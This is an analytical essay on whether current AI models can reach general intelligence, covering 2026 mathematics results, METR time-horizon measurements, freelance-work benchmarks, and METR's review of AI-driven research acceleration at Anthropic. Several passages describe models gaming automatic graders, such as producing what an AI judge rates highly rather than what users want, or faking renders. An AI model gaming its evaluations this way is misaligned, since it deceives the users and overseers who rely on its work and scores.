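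*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says active learning could in theory explain the entire gap but probably doesn't, because what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative. BabyLM's results are mixed. Many entrants arranged the training text from easy to hard, which helped little, but this wasn't active learning because the researchers chose the order. The third round added a track in which models could learn from a larger model's feedback, and an interactive method based on reinforcement learning was among the winners. A better test would train two copies of a network on equal amounts of data from something as broad as a child's first years, with one copy choosing its data and the other receiving a random selection.

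### Whether companies can buy the missing data

Companies may not need to know the cause if they can pay for enough data. Patel argues that most recent progress came from paying for data. For each skill, he writes, at least hundreds of experts produce examples, write marking criteria and explain their reasoning. Firms that recruit these experts advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

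As evidence that data drives progress, Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way. The short lag is suggestive, but methods also spread through publications and when researchers change jobs.

Inefficient training can still be profitable. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent developer wouldn't be worth training, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. One commenter on the essay compared focusing too much on sample efficiency to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths. Patel replied that it makes sense for labs to keep scaling what works, but that the comparison with people still shows what they have to solve to reach AGI.

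Whether it is profitable to teach a model a skill depends on how many people do the same work. Suppose the experts and computation for one skill cost $10 million, and the model then saves $50,000 a year for each worker who would have done the task. With 100,000 workers, the company recovers its money in less than a day. With 20, it takes ten years, and the task may have changed by then. For much specialised work, there may also be no data to buy, because only a few people know how to do it and they have never written it down.

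Laboratories' answer is to automate AI research first and let the resulting systems work out how to learn from less data. A system doesn't have to learn efficiently to discover an efficient method, so the plan isn't circular, though some of Patel's readers complain that it is. The system does have to become good at research with the data that laboratories can give it, and experiments on small networks are at least quick to run and easy to score.

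Until then, how much bought data can achieve depends on how much jobs differ from one another. Patel thinks that many jobs require people to deal every day with problems unlike anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote. But even rare jobs usually include common tasks. A specialist in medieval land law, for example, mostly reads, compares documents and writes, and a model can practise those skills on other material. How much data the model needs for the rest of the job depends on how well it can transfer what it practised, an ability Sutskever thinks models lack.

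## Famous theorems solved, ordinary jobs not

Mathematics is where practice on checkable problems has taken models furthest. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score had been about 5% when that tier came out in July 2025. Models then settled several famous open questions within weeks of each other:

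- **Navier–Stokes.** An OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve this Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recounts.
- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** Give every variable one of k labels, with rules that link pairs of variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. OpenAI's models proved that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where nearly all the rules can hold at once from cases where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.
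- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The problem 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis said that any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm with no human input.
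- **The Riemann hypothesis.** It says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

 

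In his essay, Patel treats this progress in mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. But eleven days later, he described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that couldn't edit his videos.

### Predictions that failed

Several people had expected the mathematics to take much longer, or not to come from language models at all. When the first FrontierMath problems came out in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Models scored 94% on them in under two years. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% by the end of 2026.

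Tao was guessing at a date, but other researchers tried to explain what the models lack. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, in which they changed the names and numbers in school word problems, or added an irrelevant remark, and saw models' scores drop. *GSM-Symbolic* suggested that current models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy steps from their training data. LeCun told Kantrowitz in March 2025 that scaling up LLMs would produce something with a gigantic memory, "not a system that can invent solutions to new problems".

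The 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only retrieve. Nobody had written down a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for a model to remember. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the model invented a completely new construction for its proof. LeCun can still reply that he was talking about scale alone, and that the 2026 models also had reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. His claim about scaling would then stand, but what had to be added to scale would be much smaller than he suggested.

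Patel quotes a narrower doubt from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts that AI has progressed more on tasks like finding counterexamples than on building theories. But he replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord describes, so those abilities matter less for well-defined problems than people assumed.

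### What happens on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects. It contains 240 projects sourced from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. They include work in architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The model gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

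At launch in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Newer models have probably done better.

Some of the failures are subtle and others are obvious. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and Fable 5's version looked good at first, but a closer look showed flaws in the prongs. Another client wanted renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

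The test gives no credit for a project that an AI gets 90% right, even if a person could finish it in ten minutes. It is strict enough that a second professional given the same brief probably wouldn't match the first one every time. A 15.8% automation rate therefore means that a client couldn't leave the work entirely to an AI, though AI may still be useful on the other 84%.

Epoch tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and gives partial credit. The results are similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither their successors nor four other models met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

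### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known evidence of rapid progress on work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

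Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

With h at 16 hours and β at 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task. These numbers are close to those published for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The same curve gives a 99% chance only for tasks of about ten minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low standard for a technology whose main problem is reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

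Even within METR's own tasks, factors other than length affect whether a model succeeds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus solved some of the hardest tasks and METR saw too few failures to locate its limit.

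Estimates of the pace have also risen. METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters at the AI Futures Project cut their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Over a year, the horizon grows about 3-fold if it doubles every seven months and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

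METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind those figures are estimates.

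### What the horizon leaves out

METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who knew the project might need far less time. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and under holistic grading.

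The link between length and difficulty disappears on the Remote Labor Index, where models succeeded about as often on projects that took professionals a long time as on short ones. They couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. A single time horizon for "work" would average over abilities that don't vary together.

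The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks of this kind, though. METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and in the update it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few such tasks to fit a convincing trend.

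The investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between METR's chart and real work is huge. Using data Google and OpenAI released about their internal tasks, he found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave figures 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Some of that gap comes from how people measure time. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR hired. If the full factor of ten applies, the messiness of real work only has to explain the remaining factor of three or four. But Naam also finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June, and a fixed difference between experts and newcomers can't explain that increase.

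### Checking an answer and trying again

The most popular explanation for the uneven profile is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Some arithmetic shows how much a checker is worth. If a model finds a proof in one attempt out of a thousand, a thousand independent attempts include at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

A proof checker identifies which of a model's attempts are correct, and training can then make similar attempts more common. Without a checker, the user has many plausible proofs and doesn't know which to believe.

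When correct answers are rare, the checker must almost never accept a wrong one. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of a thousand attempts, it accepts the correct one and about ten wrong ones, so about 91% of what it accepts is wrong. Lean's error rate on proofs is close to zero, but nobody has a comparably reliable checker for bathroom designs.

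The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for its freelance projects. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the work the judge accepted. A model trained to get that judge's approval would learn to fake renders. Something like this may already happen with other graders. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and poor at working out what the user wanted.

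Patel's second condition, which he calls grindability, is that a model must be able to make thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing itself over and over. A business strategy has a measurable result, but the company can't go back to the same starting point and try another one.

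For desk work, the two conditions can be hard to satisfy together. A model can edit the same footage a thousand ways, but no program can reliably pick the best version. Patel's audience could judge, but he can release each episode to them only once. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more generally that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that slow contact with the real world is the only such source. That seems too strong, because models got much better at mathematics over the past year without such contact, but it is plausible for work whose problems come from customers and colleagues.

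Neither condition explains everything:

| Task | Can software check it? | Can a model retry it freely? | Models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated conjecture | Yes | Yes | Many famous successes |
| Transcribing music | Largely | Yes | Poor |
| Digital art | No | Yes | Sometimes professional quality |
| Designing an AI evaluation | No | Yes | Not yet useful to METR |
| Editing a podcast | No | Yes | Not good enough for Patel |

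Music transcription should be easy to train, since a computer can generate a recording from any score and compare the model's transcription with the original. Digital art should be hard to train because it lacks a comparable check. Ease of checking seems to explain which skills developers can train easily, but not necessarily which ones they have trained.

### The data that laboratories buy

Models may be good at what their developers trained them to do. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that divides the economy into narrower and narrower jobs, such as buying a foreign company with borrowed money. An expert in each job designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and laboratories buy these environments by the thousand.

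This explanation fits the table well. The web is full of digital art, and there may have been little demand for training in music transcription. It would also explain how the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold without any reliable automatic judge. But outsiders can't see what the laboratories bought, so they can attribute almost any strength or weakness to data after the fact. The data explanation also overlaps with the one based on checking, because laboratories have more reason to buy environments that software can grade.

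Cindy Wu, in a reply that Patel discusses, argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy goals into training targets that a model won't game. If she's right, buying environments moves the difficulty to the people who write the criteria. Patel answers that some measures of general ability are already precise, such as how fast a model masters a game it has never seen. Those measures may help researchers find better learning methods, but a model can't learn from them what makes a good podcast.

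### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

A dispute about small models bears on how far this kind of training can go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

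An example with two problems shows how that can happen. Suppose the original model solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model never solves the second. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

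One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found valid solutions, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. But in a June 2025 reply, Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model kept its advantage at large k.

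Other researchers responded by changing the training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then handle longer combinations. Training it to imitate its own correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect. This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, provided it already has the component skills.

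For long tasks, the distinction matters less than the dispute suggests. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model that becomes more accurate on each step can go from almost always failing at a long proof to usually succeeding. Even if training only sharpened each step, the model can now do something it would not have done before in any realistic number of attempts. Training still needs an occasional success to build on and some way to recognise it. An editor model may well produce a superb cut now and then, but the training process has no way to identify it.

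### A record search within mathematics

Mathematics has uneven results of its own. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

One solution in fractions is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and similar constructions produce infinitely many more solutions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to produce its infinitely many solutions. This curve has rank 1, and most curves people come across have a very low rank.

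Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Roughly, it builds a family of curves that all have fairly high rank, then looks for members whose rank is exceptionally high.

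The search suits current methods well. A computer can rate candidates quickly, try any number of them, and confirm a record by checking that 32 points are independent. The record advanced three times in four months, after advancing once in the previous 18 years, as one would expect from the checking explanation.

But mathematicians mainly want to know whether ranks have a limit, and a record can't settle that, because a curve of rank 32 could exist whether the limit is 32 or there is no limit. An answer needs a theory, or at least a kind of proof that nobody has found, and there is no score for getting closer to one. The case supports Ord's doubt about new ideas, though not very strongly, because the question may just be harder than the ones that were solved in October, and at least one of those did need a new construction.

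### What could have been predicted

The oldest candidate explanation is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier for computers to match adults at intelligence tests or checkers than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought only recently, so people are still bad at abstract thought, which is why it seems hard to them.

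His account predicts that AI would prove theorems before it could do plumbing, and it fits models' trouble with graphical software and real-time games. It explains their other strengths and weaknesses much less well. Models are weak at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, though both skills are at least as recent in evolutionary terms as algebra. The order in which models gained abilities doesn't fit his account either. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote fluent essays but couldn't multiply four-digit numbers.

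The checking explanation has a better record because people stated it in advance. In July 2025, when the best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Jason Wei, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, wrote that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expected AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. That November, Karpathy added that a model must be able to start over and make many attempts, which is close to Patel's grindability. Together, these claims implied that AI would do well at mathematics and poorly at video editing, and both predictions were correct.

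That person would probably have been too pessimistic about freelance work, where models improved without a dependable checker. Skills from mathematics and code may be carrying over, or laboratories may be paying for practice on each kind of job separately. Under the first explanation, but not the second, scores should also rise on jobs that nobody has built a training environment for. A laboratory that knows its own training data could test this now.

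## A search for bottlenecks inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, saw many of Anthropic's internal records of its progress, which AI laboratories rarely show to outsiders. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and whether anything looked likely to slow that research down. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

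Four researchers did the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that what they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used for different kinds of training, measures of how efficient the algorithms had become, and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out the most sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests. The researchers didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

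### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark-based scale on which Kaplan had compared GPT-4o with o3. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

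The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

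Most of the team settled on "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

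Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

Tadepalli (2026) makes the best challenge to METR's 80% in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, having largely endorsed the findings in an earlier explainer. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but not in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers are getting faster has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who disputed Patel's diagnosis, doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would by itself speed up progress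 by a factor of 1.24.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up individual researchers as much as they say. His explainer had used a sevenfold speed-up to account for METR's result. He now calculates that if this were true, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. That figure fits a rule that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so a team one forty-ninth as large works one seventh as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

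If the two effects multiply, they give 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4. That matches METR's figure for all developers but is below 1.5, the bottom of its interval for Anthropic. GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the OpenAI survey leaves out part of what AI contributes, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger. His objection therefore suggests that 80% is too high, but some acceleration remains. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who similarly found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

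In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

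Both statements could be true. AI might be doing a lot of the work while progress stays at its old pace, because each gain takes more effort than the last. The situation may also have changed within weeks. But the October finding rests on measurements, so it deserves more weight than an executive's remark about the company's latest products. Tadepalli adds that DeepMind's newest public models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which is hard to explain if AI assistance now determines who is ahead. He accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

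### What METR wrote about bottlenecks

METR looked for limits on progress in algorithms, computation for training, computation for experiments, and data. It "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" of these kinds that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. But it added that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in, and concluded, "we are not confident in our current assessment." Many people have since repeated the finding without the qualifications. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the passage in full.

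METR's post on X was worded slightly differently. It said that METR had seen no "convincing evidence" of bottlenecks, so it may have seen evidence that it found unconvincing, and that it might be missing some bottlenecks. The Indian Express's heading is "No bottlenecks", and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says the researchers found there were none.

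How far a failed search should lower anyone's belief in a bottleneck depends on how likely the search was to find it. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a bottleneck exists, and d the probability that METR would have noticed it. After a search that finds nothing, and assuming no false alarms, the probability that one exists is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

If the prior probability of a bottleneck is 50%, METR's not noticing one lowers it to 17% if METR had an 80% chance of noticing it, but only to 41% if METR had a 30% chance. Nobody knows what that chance really was, but METR's understanding changed several times in eleven weeks, so a twelfth week might have changed it again.

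For some kinds of limit, d must be close to zero. The index measures performance on well-specified tasks whose results someone can grade, and METR looked for limits on raising those scores. Even if frozen weights keep a model from becoming a good video editor, Anthropic could still gain points on the index at twice the old rate throughout 2027, with plenty of data and computation, and its records would show no bottleneck. METR acknowledges that it doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and less clearly specified work.

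The search was also only for bottlenecks in the next 12 months. It therefore provides little evidence about the main question in the dispute about LLMs, which is whether the present kind of model could reach general intelligence given any amount of time, data and computation. METR's finding does count against the expectation, held by several critics of scaling, that models are about to stop improving at the things they already do well. The people with the most detailed records saw little sign of this.

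### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that wasn't already public, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. A reader therefore can't tell which of the four limits METR changed its mind about, or why.

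Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

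McCandlish's reason is plausible. It also implies that the more precisely a laboratory knows what limits its models and how to remove the limit, the less likely it is to publish that knowledge, because the knowledge becomes more useful to competitors. Sutskever has similarly kept quiet about his explanation for poor generalisation.

The public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic differed in how they described AI's effect on the company's research speed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic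 that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

METR isn't a fully independent check either. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's permission to return, and it acknowledges that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, told readers the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

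METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to fit it together. Anthropic's staff know far more than outsiders about what limits their models, but by METR's account they haven't settled the question.

### Forecasters move to 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Until recently, the group thought AI was progressing more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%.

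Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They estimated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. A simple way to get about the same number is to take 80% of the increase over the old rate:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.6 with its high figure of 3. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the group's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. The comparison with the February grading is a little unfair, because the grading covered many measures of AI progress and this estimate covers only the acceleration due to AI at one company.

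All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks. They reach the first forecast by several routes:

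| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report for themselves | Mid-2028 |

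Research taste is skill at choosing experiments worth running, and the group regards it as the main thing AI researchers still lack. The agreement between the rows is less reassuring than it looks, because several depend on data from Anthropic and all assume the recent trend will continue or speed up.

Lifland and colleagues also tried to work out why their model had been so wrong. They considered bad parameter values and faults in the model's structure, and one of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI that is close to replacing human programmers. But they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In one of their extrapolations, matching METR's estimate requires that each recent point gained on the index multiplied the speed of software research by more than earlier points did. This points to where the model went wrong but not why, and unless they know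 why the multiplier grew, they can't say whether it will keep growing.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting. He was more surprised that METR's findings had surprised anyone, since the laboratories had been saying much the same for months. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

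Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives some reason to trust the faster forecasts. Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, missed by the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

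This record is a good reason to discount a forecaster's feeling that something is too fast to be true. It's a weaker guide to the second forecast, which covers all tasks, because benchmark scores and revenue can rise quickly while models still can't learn a job. Tadepalli points out that people who expect general AI to take a long time often accept that AI research will become automated. They doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step.

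### Whether automated research would find what is missing

Patel gives the best argument that the next step would be short. He expects superintelligence by 2030, although he thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything. A computer can check many results in AI research, as in mathematics, such as a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. An improvement to a learning method also usually spreads beyond the field where it was found. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for writing and images. They got reasoning models to work on high-school mathematics and simple code, and people now use them for much else. So even automated researchers with narrow skills could find improvements that make models better at everything, and Patel imagines them making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

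If that is right, nobody needs to diagnose the obstacle first. Thousands of AI agents could try changes to the training method and keep the ones that raised the scores. One of those changes might supply whatever was missing, even if nobody fully understood the change.

The weak point of such a search is its scores, because it can only find what they reward. One measure Patel proposes is how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 Astra outdid the typical person on that measure in ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel still couldn't use GPT-6 as his video editor. Perhaps those games were too simple, or the model had practised on similar ones. Either way, an automated search aimed at that score would have come close to the maximum without finding what a video editor needs.

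*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this would happen generally. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed thinks that models get good at what they practise, and that for most work the laboratories have nothing for them to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating and raising money, but it has few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. Training on advice is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. Code is the exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself.

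Reed expects two obvious repairs to fail:

- **Learning from less data.** A model that needs a thousand times fewer examples still can't learn from none.
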